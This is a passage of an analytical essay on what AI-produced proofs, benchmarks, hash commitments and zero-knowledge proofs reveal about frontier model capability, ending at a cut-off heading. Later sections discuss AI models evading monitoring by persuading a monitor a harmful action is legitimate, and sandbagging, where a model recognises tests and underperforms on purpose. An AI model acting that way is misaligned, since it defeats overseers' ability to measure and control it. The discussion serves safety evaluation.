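Their own benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, adds a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered both important and difficult. The library already had Lean statements for 50 of them. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with no internet access and limits of $300 and 72 hours, and comparator checked the proofs. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

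The score excludes the most famous result because the attempt cost $405, which was over the $300 limit. In 1931, Erdős began to study sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}. He asked whether the largest member of a set of *n* numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. For these two sets, the largest member divided by 2ⁿ is 8/16 and 7/16 respectively. GPT-6 Astra proved that this ratio can be as small as you like, so the answer is no. The attempt went over the limit only because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the testers had metered it at an older model's lower rates.

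They then made further attempts with larger budgets, and these raised the number of conjectures solved to five. The repeated attempts show how reliably the model could solve each one:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74, on graphs that are almost two-colourable | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126, on the prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1, on sets with different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
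| 548, on trees inside graphs | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571, on how many edges a graph can have | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The table shows that the model solved two of the conjectures every time and may have been lucky with two others. Readers could not have seen this difference if OpenAI had published only the five Lean proofs, which would all have looked equally convincing. Nor could they have worked out the total cost from the costs of the successful attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that reaching the five took over $220,000 of computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

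The benchmark may still understate the models' mathematical ability, because they have to formalise every proof within the budget. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. The list also reflects Bloom's taste and covers only part of mathematics. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on conjectures drawn at random from recent papers.

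### Which claims suit which evidence?

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) sets out a template for claims about AI's mathematical ability, in which each "some" is a blank to fill in: some AI tools will be able to do some research tasks in some fields, at some expense, with some human supervision, some success rate and some level of correctness.

A machine-checkable result shows correctness better than any benchmark, because readers can check it themselves. It is well suited to showing that AI can do a particular thing at all, especially if the problem is famous and someone else wrote the statement. A 99% test score for Claude would not make the Riemann proof any more convincing as a theorem.

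Measuring a model's success rate, expense and need for supervision requires a benchmark, preferably one that an outsider runs. Comparing models also requires one, since two laboratories' best theorems may have come from very different problems and budgets. Theorems are almost no help in judging whether a model is dependable at everyday work, which requires a test that repeats everyday tasks, as *Humanity's First Exam* does with simple questions.

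Neither benchmark scores nor machine-checkable results are good evidence that a model can't do something. GPT-6 Astra's 3% score on FrontierMath Erdős was accurate for one $300 attempt, but the model solved three more of the conjectures with a larger budget and more attempts.

For an unreleased model, the best available evidence is an outside tester's run on statements fixed in advance. Epoch AI had the access needed for such a run on GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anyone with the model's Lean proofs can check the successes, but readers have to trust Epoch AI about the 66 failures and about which model it was running. Running the same benchmark on committed weights could reduce the need for that trust.

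## What does publishing a result give away, and can a laboratory prove that it has one without showing it?

A published proof gives rivals the ideas in it, as OpenAI's October release seems to have done for Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis. Rivals can also train their models on the proof, and if it comes with Lean code, they know that every step is sound.

Publishing a result doesn't reveal the model's weights. A 70-page paper is less than a megabyte of plain text, while a model with 400 billion weights takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A proof of 17 million lines is much larger than a paper, but it doesn't determine the weights either, because many different models could have written the same file.

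Summaries of a model's reasoning reveal more than the finished proof does, because they can include failed approaches and the order in which the model tried things. Rivals could use this information to skip the dead ends or to train a model to work the same way. Even edited records contain useful hints about method. For example, another company could build a platform like Prove2Me from the description in Anthropic's record of the Fermat project.

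Some results are dangerous to publish, such as a working attack on software that people still use. Every announcement, however brief, also reveals that someone was able to solve the problem. Suppose a company thinks a $10 million attempt has a 5% chance of success. The attempt is worth making only if a solution is worth more than $200 million. If news of a rival's success raises the company's estimate to 50%, that threshold falls to $20 million.

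### The Navier–Stokes race

The events of September 2026 show how quickly a company can act on such news. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the velocity *u* and pressure *p* of a fluid that can't be compressed. For a fluid of density 1, they are:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*  and  ∇·*u* = 0

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of moving fluid. The terms on the right are the effects of pressure, viscosity (internal friction, with strength *ν*) and any outside force *f*. The second equation means the fluid keeps its volume. Without viscosity, these become the Euler equations.

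The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements. According to statements A and B, a fluid that starts out smooth, with no outside force, stays smooth forever, either in infinite space (A) or in a pattern that repeats in every direction (B). According to C and D, a smooth start and a smooth force can lead to a breakdown in the same two settings. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, a vortex forms in a fluid that starts at rest. The vortex shrinks and speeds up without limit in a finite time. The growing terms in the equation cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth, and the total energy stays finite.

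Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Alpöge. The two teams solved different problems:

| Equations | Viscosity | Outside force | Who proved that the fluid can break down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | No | Smooth | Buckmaster and Alpöge |
| Euler | No | None | OpenAI |
| Navier–Stokes | Yes | Smooth | OpenAI |
| Navier–Stokes | Yes | None | Neither team |

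Buckmaster and Alpöge built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which uses the outside force to make the equations break down. Scientific American reports that progress was slow for most of a year, until they got their Euler result on 15 August. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They treated the project as a personal collaboration, although Alpöge works for Anthropic.

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September, by its own account, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. They asked some groups of agents to prove A or B and others to prove C or D. They also tried easier problems, and nearly 100 agents settled the problem for the Euler equations without a force in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes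 and gave them the Euler solution. Staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean, though the code does not follow the paper's argument exactly.

The rumour was exaggerated. OpenAI later realised that it concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had solved the Euler equations with a force, which is not a Millennium problem. The rumour still prompted OpenAI to start an effort that solved one. OpenAI said it also tried because its model had suddenly improved, so it might have made the attempt before long anyway.

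The two sides spoke on 6 September. OpenAI says it made contact because it thought the others had also solved Navier–Stokes, and that it offered a joint announcement recognising their priority. Buckmaster says he had written to the company three days earlier to explain that the rumour was probably about his own project. By his account, OpenAI now offered to let him either publish the Euler result, with OpenAI publishing Navier–Stokes the next day, or write the Navier–Stokes paper himself and credit the model. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI did not want Alpöge as a co-author because he works for a competitor. Buckmaster declined both offers. He and Alpöge published their results on 7 September, before making the papers readable, and OpenAI announced its own the next day.

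They also disagreed about how much people had helped the model. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that the model had received only the problem statement, and that he learned during the call that a whole team had been involved. OpenAI's published account supports him about the team, since it describes staff choosing easier problems, moving agents and passing on ideas.

The most serious question is whether OpenAI benefited from the drafts that Buckmaster and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw their work before its release. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Buckmaster was suspicious because very few people were trying to make the equations break down with a smooth force. But OpenAI says it tried all four versions of the problem, which would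 explain how its agents reached versions C and D without a hint. OpenAI also says the proofs differ significantly, which is good evidence that the model did not copy a proof, but weaker evidence that it had no hint about where to look. Axios said the dispute raised the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

Complete records might settle the matter. *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026) called on OpenAI to disclose its prompts, agents and training data, and when it used them. Woit also looked for the source of the rumour, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said was on the internet. The earliest online version Woit could find dated from 4 September, three days after OpenAI says it started. An advisory group that OpenAI consulted has since asked companies to release details of how they get such results. The group would prefer companies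 to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use.

More disclosure would reveal more about the company, and OpenAI's post already contains enough for a rough estimate of its resources. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, the 130 billion tokens spent on Navier–Stokes would come to about 41 tokens per second for each agent. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens spent on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million.

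Willison compares the race to computer security, where just a rumour of a bug can now be enough for someone's AI agents to find it, as the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy has pointed out. A laboratory that wants to keep its lead may therefore have to hide that it has a result until it is ready to publish.

### Committing to a file

A laboratory can still prove that it committed to an answer by a certain date. Suppose its model has found that a famous conjecture is false, and the laboratory wants to commit to that answer today but reveal it in March.

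1. It writes the word "false" in a file and adds a random value, such as 64 random hexadecimal digits.
2. It publishes the hash of the file, and nothing else.
3. In March it publishes the file. Anyone can compute the hash and compare it with the one from today.

Without the random value, anyone could hash "true" and "false" and see which one matched. The random value prevents this because they would also have to guess its digits, and there are about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. A long report is much harder to guess than one word, but adding a random value is easy.

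If the hashes match in March, the laboratory must have had that exact file when it published the hash, since there is no known way to find two files with the same hash. The file could still be someone else's work. Until March, readers can't learn anything about the conjecture from the hash.

Anthropic made commitments of this kind on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and more than 99% had no patch yet, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published hashes of reports on several unpatched flaws and of programs that exploited them. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. They acknowledge in a footnote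 that the files "could be empty", since a hash proves nothing about what is in them.

A dishonest company could also commit to every possible answer and reveal only the right one. For ten yes-or-no questions, it would need 1,024 files. Readers can guard against this by counting the commitments that a company never opens. Anthropic now keeps a public ledger that makes this count possible. Anthropic (2026) reports that the ledger had 7,349 hashes on 2 November. If Anthropic withdraws a commitment, the hash stays on the list with a note.

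The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence than the hashes. They come from Anthropic's own records, and the company warns that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Checking when a hash appeared requires an old copy of the page saved by someone outside the company.

For flaws that are still secret, the best evidence comes from people who have seen them. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic hired the firms, so readers have to trust its choice of reviewers, but the firms judged the contents of the reports, which a hash can't show. Anthropic had told maintainers about 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for only 629, so it had good reason to keep most of the details private.

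### Proving that a proof exists

A zero-knowledge proof, unlike a hash, can show that a hidden file contains a valid proof. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a method that works for any theorem with a formal proof, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains. A computer translates the question "does this theorem have a proof of at most this length?" into the puzzle of colouring each dot in a network red, green or blue so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Anyone can construct the network from the theorem, and someone who has a proof can turn that proof into a valid colouring.

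To convince a sceptic, the owner of the proof repeats three steps:

1. The owner swaps the three colours at random, for example by making every red dot blue and every blue dot red, and publishes a separate commitment to the colour of each dot.
2. The sceptic picks one line.
3. The owner opens the commitments for the two dots it joins, which must have different colours.

The sceptic sees only two different colours each time, and can't work out the whole colouring because the owner swaps the colours before every round. If the owner is bluffing, at least one line must join two dots of the same colour. In a network with 1,000 lines, a bluff has at most a 99.9% chance of going undetected in each round, and at most about a 1 in 22,000 chance of going undetected for 10,000 rounds. Someone could use this method to show that they had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while revealing only an upper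 limit on its length.

The networks for real theorems would be enormous, so modern systems use more efficient methods and produce a single short file that anyone can check. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built zkPi, the first such system for Lean. It handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in Mathlib, in at most four and a half minutes each, according to SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*.

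zkPi could not handle Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whatever its length. Wang and colleagues point out that zkPi lacks several features of Lean, including quotient types. Alpöge's theorems depend on an axiom about these types, `Quot.sound`.

Wang and colleagues got round this by running the nanoda kernel inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs an ordinary program on secret inputs and proves that it ran correctly. Their system, macroLean, supports all of Lean but is very slow. For the theorem that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* for all natural numbers, Lean can check the 61 KB proof file in 2.6 milliseconds, but the zero-knowledge proof took 16 minutes to produce. That proof was 4 KB long and took 0.3 seconds to check.

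About 14 of those 16 minutes were spent on a final step that hides the proof and takes roughly the same time for any theorem. The other two minutes were spent on work that grows with the proof, and this part took about 46,000 times as long as an ordinary check. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*, a page of timings for Lean's own kernel, lists 11.2 minutes for an export called "navier-stokes-euler". At the same ratio, the zero-knowledge version would take about a year.

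The export of the Riemann proof takes up 61.6 GB, about a million times as much as the file for *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*. The export of all of Mathlib is only 5.9 GB, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*. Nanoda needed nearly 28 minutes on 80 threads to check the Riemann export, so the same ratio gives roughly two centuries. This is a crude estimate based on a student prototype. A laboratory could divide the work among thousands of machines, write faster software, and start from the later version of 76,000 lines. Memory may also be an obstacle. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) describes an earlier system, for a simpler kind of logic, that needed a separate commitment for every intermediate step, so its memory use grew with the full length of the proof.

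Proving each lemma separately would keep the jobs small, but readers would see the statement of every lemma, and a list of lemmas reveals most of the plan of a proof.

Hiding a proof also makes it harder to recover from a bug in the checker. After Lean's developers fixed the bug behind the false Collatz proof, anyone could recheck published proofs with the new version, but only the owner of a hidden proof could recheck it. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that Trail of Bits got a false claim past Google's verifier by exploiting bugs in the checking program. Google has since fixed those bugs.

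### Proving that an attack works

Google's proof concerned an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects many cryptocurrencies. The attack would need a quantum computer far larger than any that exists. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, March 2026) announced that Google had reduced the required size about twentyfold, to fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Google wanted people to know how urgent it was to replace the old cryptography, without giving attackers instructions. After talking to the US government, it published zero-knowledge proofs in place of its designs.

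The secret input was a quantum circuit for the most important step of the attack. A program simulated the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers and counted the resources the circuit used. The public learned only that the circuit had passed and stayed within certain limits, such as 1,175 error-corrected qubits for one version. A circuit that gave a wrong answer for one input in 1,000 would have had about a 1 in 8,300 chance of passing.

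The same technique could show that a program has an exploitable flaw. The secret input would be the data that triggers the flaw, and the public output would show that the program had done something it should never do. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers could use this to report flaws responsibly. However, the program has to run inside the virtual machine. A check that normally took Lean a few milliseconds took up to two minutes there, even before the final step, so a large program such as a web browser could be impractically slow. The proof also has to identify the vulnerable program, which may be enough for an attacker's AI agents to find the flaw.

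Google's secret lasted two months. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Craig Gidney, who had found the improved circuits, explains that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, studied the team's earlier papers and then published circuits that need similar resources. One of the earlier papers had described a more efficient way to multiply for a different purpose, and multiplication uses more resources than any other part of the attack. To protect the circuits, Google would have had to keep that paper secret too.

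Gidney expected the secret to come out within a year anyway. He thinks that announcing a hidden solution draws many more people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can be enough to help someone find it. His example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Gidney concludes, "We should just publish openly." That may be right for an attack that nobody can carry out yet, but if attackers could use a software flaw today, a two-month delay could leave enough time to write and distribute a patch.

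### The secret discoveries of late 2026

In December 2026, governments asked the public to act on cryptographic evidence it could not see. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat…* (The Record, December 2026) reported that unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use had led US officials to urge a faster switch, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency said the discoveries were separate from the lattice cryptography results that Anthropic had just published.

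A hash of the technical report would let people check, once the details came out, whether the officials had known what they implied they knew. That would help people judge how much to trust the officials' next warning, but the hash would not help anyone decide whether to hurry.

If the attack already works in practice, the officials could demonstrate it simply, without a zero-knowledge proof. Independent cryptographers could generate new keys, publish the public half of each and challenge the officials to recover the secret half. Anyone could check the answer in moments, and it need not reveal the method. But if the attack still takes too much computing to use on full-size keys, the officials could break only shorter ones, which other people may be able to break with known methods. A proof like Google's would then be more useful, because it can establish an upper limit on how much computing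 an attack would take, even if nobody has carried it out.

From either demonstration, attackers would learn which system is vulnerable, and from a precise figure for the resources an attack needs, they would learn how good a method to look for. The officials could limit what attackers learn by proving a deliberately loose bound. Their warning has already revealed that there is something to find, so a demonstration now would add less risk than it would have before.

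Giving no evidence also carries a risk. Babbush and Neven argue that unsupported claims about broken cryptography can themselves be an attack on a cryptocurrency, because its value depends on public confidence. Organisations that already plan to replace their cryptography, as Google does by 2029, would mostly just spend the money sooner in response to a false alarm. Organisations without a plan have more reason to ask for proof.

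## What can outsiders conclude when a laboratory publishes nothing?

If a model produced a valid proof, it can do at least that much, so the proof is a lower bound on its capability. The lack of a published proof doesn't give an upper bound, because the laboratory may have tried and failed, never tried, or succeeded but did not publish, and outsiders can't tell which.

OpenAI had published nothing on VP ≠ VNP when Anthropic released its proof on 23 November. Less than four hours later, OpenAI released its own proof, with Lean code. It had almost certainly done most of that work before Anthropic's release, so anyone who took its silence as a sign of inability would have been wrong.

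A laboratory can also keep a whole model from the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers an internal model known only as Model 2. In mid-July it was the company's most capable model, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 overall. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public record ends with the previous generation.

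### When silence is evidence

The evaluation group METR counts some silences as evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the company's evidence was inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field. In a June progress report, METR (2026) also listed "noteworthy absences of evidence" among the things it considers.

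If nobody has reported that Opus 4.6 can do something, that is good evidence that it can't, because the model was public. Someone might think there is a 10% chance that a model can automate research in some field. If it can, and thousands of people have used it for months, the chance that nobody would have reported it might be only 10%. Hearing nothing should then lower the estimate from 10% to about 1%. But if only the company's employees can use the model, the chance of hearing nothing might be 80% even if the model has the ability, so the estimate should fall only to about 8%.

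In the report that METR reviewed, Anthropic mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarised a staff survey.

### Why a seller reveals a weak product

A laboratory with an unreleased model decides what outsiders hear about it, so the meaning of its silence depends on what it wants them to believe. Economists have studied this problem for sellers who know more than their customers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie, but may stay silent or say only "there are at least six apples in the box". Customers should take that to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing about a box, they should assume it is empty.

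Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result, in which buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product. Economists call the process "unravelling". In a simple example, many laboratories have models whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1. Each laboratory can prove its model's exact quality for free, and investors value a silent laboratory at the average quality of all the silent ones.

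If no laboratory publishes, the average quality of the silent laboratories is 0.5, so every laboratory above 0.5 gains by publishing its proof. The laboratories still silent then range from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too. The average falls to 0.125, and the process continues until only a laboratory with a quality of 0 has no reason to publish.

Grossman's argument applies only to claims that customers can check. A doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" has disclosed nothing, because nobody can test what "best" means. The same is true of a laboratory that calls an unreleased model its most capable yet. A Lean proof is much more like a label on a box of apples, because it supports an exact claim of the form "at least this much".

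### Why some laboratories would still stay silent

Unravelling stops early if publishing harms the laboratory, for example by giving ideas to rivals. Let *c* be the size of that loss, and let *t* be the quality at which a laboratory does equally well by publishing or staying silent. At that quality, it gets *t* − *c* if it publishes and the average quality of the silent group if it doesn't. Quality in that group ranges from 0 to *t* and so averages *t*/2.

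*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*

At a cost of 0.1, laboratories below 0.2 stay silent. At a cost of 0.5 or more, none of them publish.

Silence can also survive when publishing is free, if some laboratories have nothing to publish. The economist Ronald Dye analysed this case in 1985. Suppose that there are 200 laboratories and only half have evidence of their model's quality. The 100 without evidence have to stay silent, and their average quality is 0.5. Of the 100 with evidence, those below some threshold *t* choose to stay silent as well. There are 100*t* of these, with an average of *t*/2. At the threshold, a laboratory does equally well by publishing or by joining the silent group:

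*t* = (100 × 0.5 + 100*t* × *t*/2) / (100 + 100*t*)

This simplifies to *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, which gives *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. About 141 laboratories are then silent, but only 41 of them are withholding evidence. Even if nine in ten laboratories had evidence, those below 0.24 could still stay silent and not be told apart from laboratories that had none.

A laboratory may lack evidence of what its model can do because it hasn't tested the model enough. GPT-6 Astra solved several of Epoch AI's Erdős conjectures only when the testers allowed a larger budget, so a company that stopped at the cheaper runs would not have known that its model could solve them. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff did not agree on how much of the company's faster progress came from AI.

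A stronger result may also be riskier to publish, for example if it is a working attack on software. Suppose every laboratory has evidence, and publishing carries no risk for most of them but far too much for the strongest tenth, those with quality above 0.9. The strongest laboratories stay silent and raise the average quality of the silent group, so outsiders overestimate weaker laboratories that also stay silent. The threshold below which these weaker laboratories stay silent is about 0.35. Laboratories below it average 0.17 and those above 0.9 average 0.95, so the whole silent group averages 0.35. More than a fifth of the silent laboratories are then in the strongest tenth.

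### Laboratories that want to look weak

All these calculations assume that laboratories want to look strong. In mathematics this was a safe assumption for Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. If one of them had published nothing for months after the other proved a famous theorem, outsiders would have had some reason to think it couldn't do the same. But a laboratory may prefer to look weak if strong models attract regulation, breach a treaty limit or encourage rivals to copy its methods.

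If the government taxed Grossman's boxes by the number of apples inside, no seller would volunteer that a box held at least six. Sellers with few apples would want to prove that they had "at most six". If they could do so by opening their boxes, unravelling would run in the opposite direction, and the tax collector could assume that every closed box was full. But a laboratory can't open a model in this way. Machine-checkable results support only "at least" claims, so when laboratories have a reason to look weak, outsiders can't tell a weak laboratory from a strong one that is hiding what its model can do, and they learn almost nothing from silence.

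A company can also use a true statement to make its progress look smaller than it is. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast. If a company wants to look slow, a sceptical reader should take "less than two" to mean "almost two", just as Grossman's customers should read "at least six" as exactly six.

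It is far from clear that Anthropic wanted to look slow. Brinsa notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies in September to slow down, warning that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors. But the number mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

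The evidence behind such judgements is mostly secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help competitors move faster. Two weeks later, an Anthropic mathematician released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A company can be eager to show what its models can prove while being reluctant to show how it builds them, so outsiders have to interpret its silence separately for each subject.

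METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it. Readers can learn more from a marked redaction than from silence. In Dye's example, weak laboratories can hide among those with no evidence, but a company that has visibly removed evidence can't claim it had none. Still, readers can't assume the hidden evidence is damaging when the company has a believable commercial reason to hide it. Cotra (2026) gives that reason some support in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observing that AI companies learn about one another's work mainly through public documents. But Cotra, who works at METR, wants companies to publish more, because safety methods spread through the same documents and outside scientists can't otherwise judge the evaluators' conclusions.

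### Why upper bounds matter for safety

Many arguments that an AI model is safe depend on what it can't do. In August Anthropic concluded that, as of 15 July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

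The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They also doubted whether Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Safety that depends on limited abilities can disappear with the next model. It also requires an upper bound on those abilities, which no collection of published theorems can provide.

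The first claim in Anthropic's argument was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to do harm without the company's monitoring detecting it. Reviewers considered the benchmark Anthropic used to measure this a poor substitute for testing whether a model could evade the real monitoring system, because it left out tactics such as convincing the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Later incidents involved such tactics. A low score therefore did not rule out the ability to evade monitoring.

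### Testing for what a model can't do

Testers usually establish an upper bound on a model's ability by trying hard to make it succeed. They give it good tools, plenty of time and many attempts, and may train it further on similar tasks. If it still fails, they conclude that it probably lacks the ability. Suppose a model fails all 100 tasks drawn at random from some category. If its true success rate were 3%, the chance of 100 failures would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3%.

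That confidence applies only to the conditions of the test. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended so heavily on the harness that a tester who tried only the standard one would have set the upper bound far too low. A test also gives no upper bound once a model passes nearly all of it, since nobody can tell how much harder the tasks could get before the model failed.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is a deeper problem because the calculation assumes that the model performs as well as it can. A company that wanted a low score could use a weak harness, cut the time limit or train the model to fail on certain subjects. A model might also underperform without anyone at the company intending it, if it recognised the test and its training had made it tend to avoid results that would lead to restrictions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* acknowledges that the company's models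 may recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than the company believes.

A failed proof doesn't show that a model is unable to prove a theorem, because a model that is able to can also submit a faulty proof, which Lean will reject. Repeated failures add no evidence of inability if the model is failing on purpose each time. A proof of inference can establish that the committed weights gave a wrong answer, but not that they were incapable of giving a right one.

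Testers can look for signs of sandbagging, such as solving hard problems but failing easier ones of the same kind. They can also train the model on correct solutions and see whether its scores jump after very few examples, which would suggest that it already had the skill. But a model that failed everything above a chosen level of difficulty could look just like a weaker model, and outsiders can't train a hidden model unless the company lets them.

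For its assessment of Anthropic's research, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with the company's researchers. According to Brinsa, it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's efforts to draw out their abilities. 春夏冬 reports that on 15 October, while the assessment was under way, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. They can observe training and safeguards from the inside, but they normally can't see information about the models' architecture. Anthropic can't block what METR publishes, but it can have information in certain categories removed, and it has the final say on what belongs in them.

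People inside the company can compare a model's test scores with its everyday work. A company that sandbags a test still wants its model to do well at writing code and running experiments, so a large gap between test scores and everyday work would be suspicious. But everyday work is hard to measure. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the models were improving only about twice as fast.

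## Could such results help to verify an international agreement on AI?

METR can study Anthropic's models because the company cooperates. Governments that agreed to limit AI would have to check on rivals with a strong motive to cheat, since a country that secretly carried on could pull ahead of those that had stopped. Most proposals for verifying such an agreement rely on tracking computer chips.

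The proposed agreements would limit computing power, training, deployment or capability:

| Limit on | Example of a rule | How inspectors might check it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | All AI chips above a certain total must be in monitored sites | Track chips from the factory and count them on site |
| Training | No training run may use more than a set number of arithmetic operations | Rerun parts of declared runs and account for the rest of the chips' time |
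| Deployment | A model must pass safety tests before wide release | Confirm that the released weights are the ones that passed |
| Capability | No model may exceed an agreed level of ability | Test the models |

Domestic law already uses thresholds for training compute. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

### Keeping track of the chips

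In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors could detect a forbidden training run. AI chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask which declared run each one came from. They would then repeat a short part of that run to confirm the answer. If a secret run used 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one chip from that run.

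Akash Wasil and colleagues compared ten methods of verifying international agreements on AI in 2024. Some, such as satellite images and whistleblowers, need no permission from the country under suspicion. Others require access to its data centres or special features in its chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines how the United States and China could verify a deal with each other. It covers three tasks: finding the chips, confirming that known chips aren't carrying out a large training run, and confirming that a test of a model was genuine. According to the report, a developer's own test results give "very little confidence" by themselves.

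*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three, which are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, could start with little preparation. Until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get round the technical layers. A 2025 Oxford Martin School report by Harack and colleagues covers many of the same methods.

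Work in 2026 has mostly developed the technical layers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the link between a data centre and the outside world, where inspectors could record all data going in and out. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current that chips draw to look for signs of undeclared work.

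*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including all of those above except Shavit's and the work from 2026. Its tables list 34 kinds of measure. Unsurprisingly, none is a public demonstration of capability, since the paper covers only agreements that rely on controlling hardware. The closest idea is in Scher and Thiergart's report, where they suggest estimating how advanced a country's AI is from the systems it deploys, either by using them or by watching their effect on the economy. A published theorem could be one more clue of this kind. But two of the most important uses of advanced AI, hacking and developing better AI, may leave few public traces.

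### A limit set in perplexity

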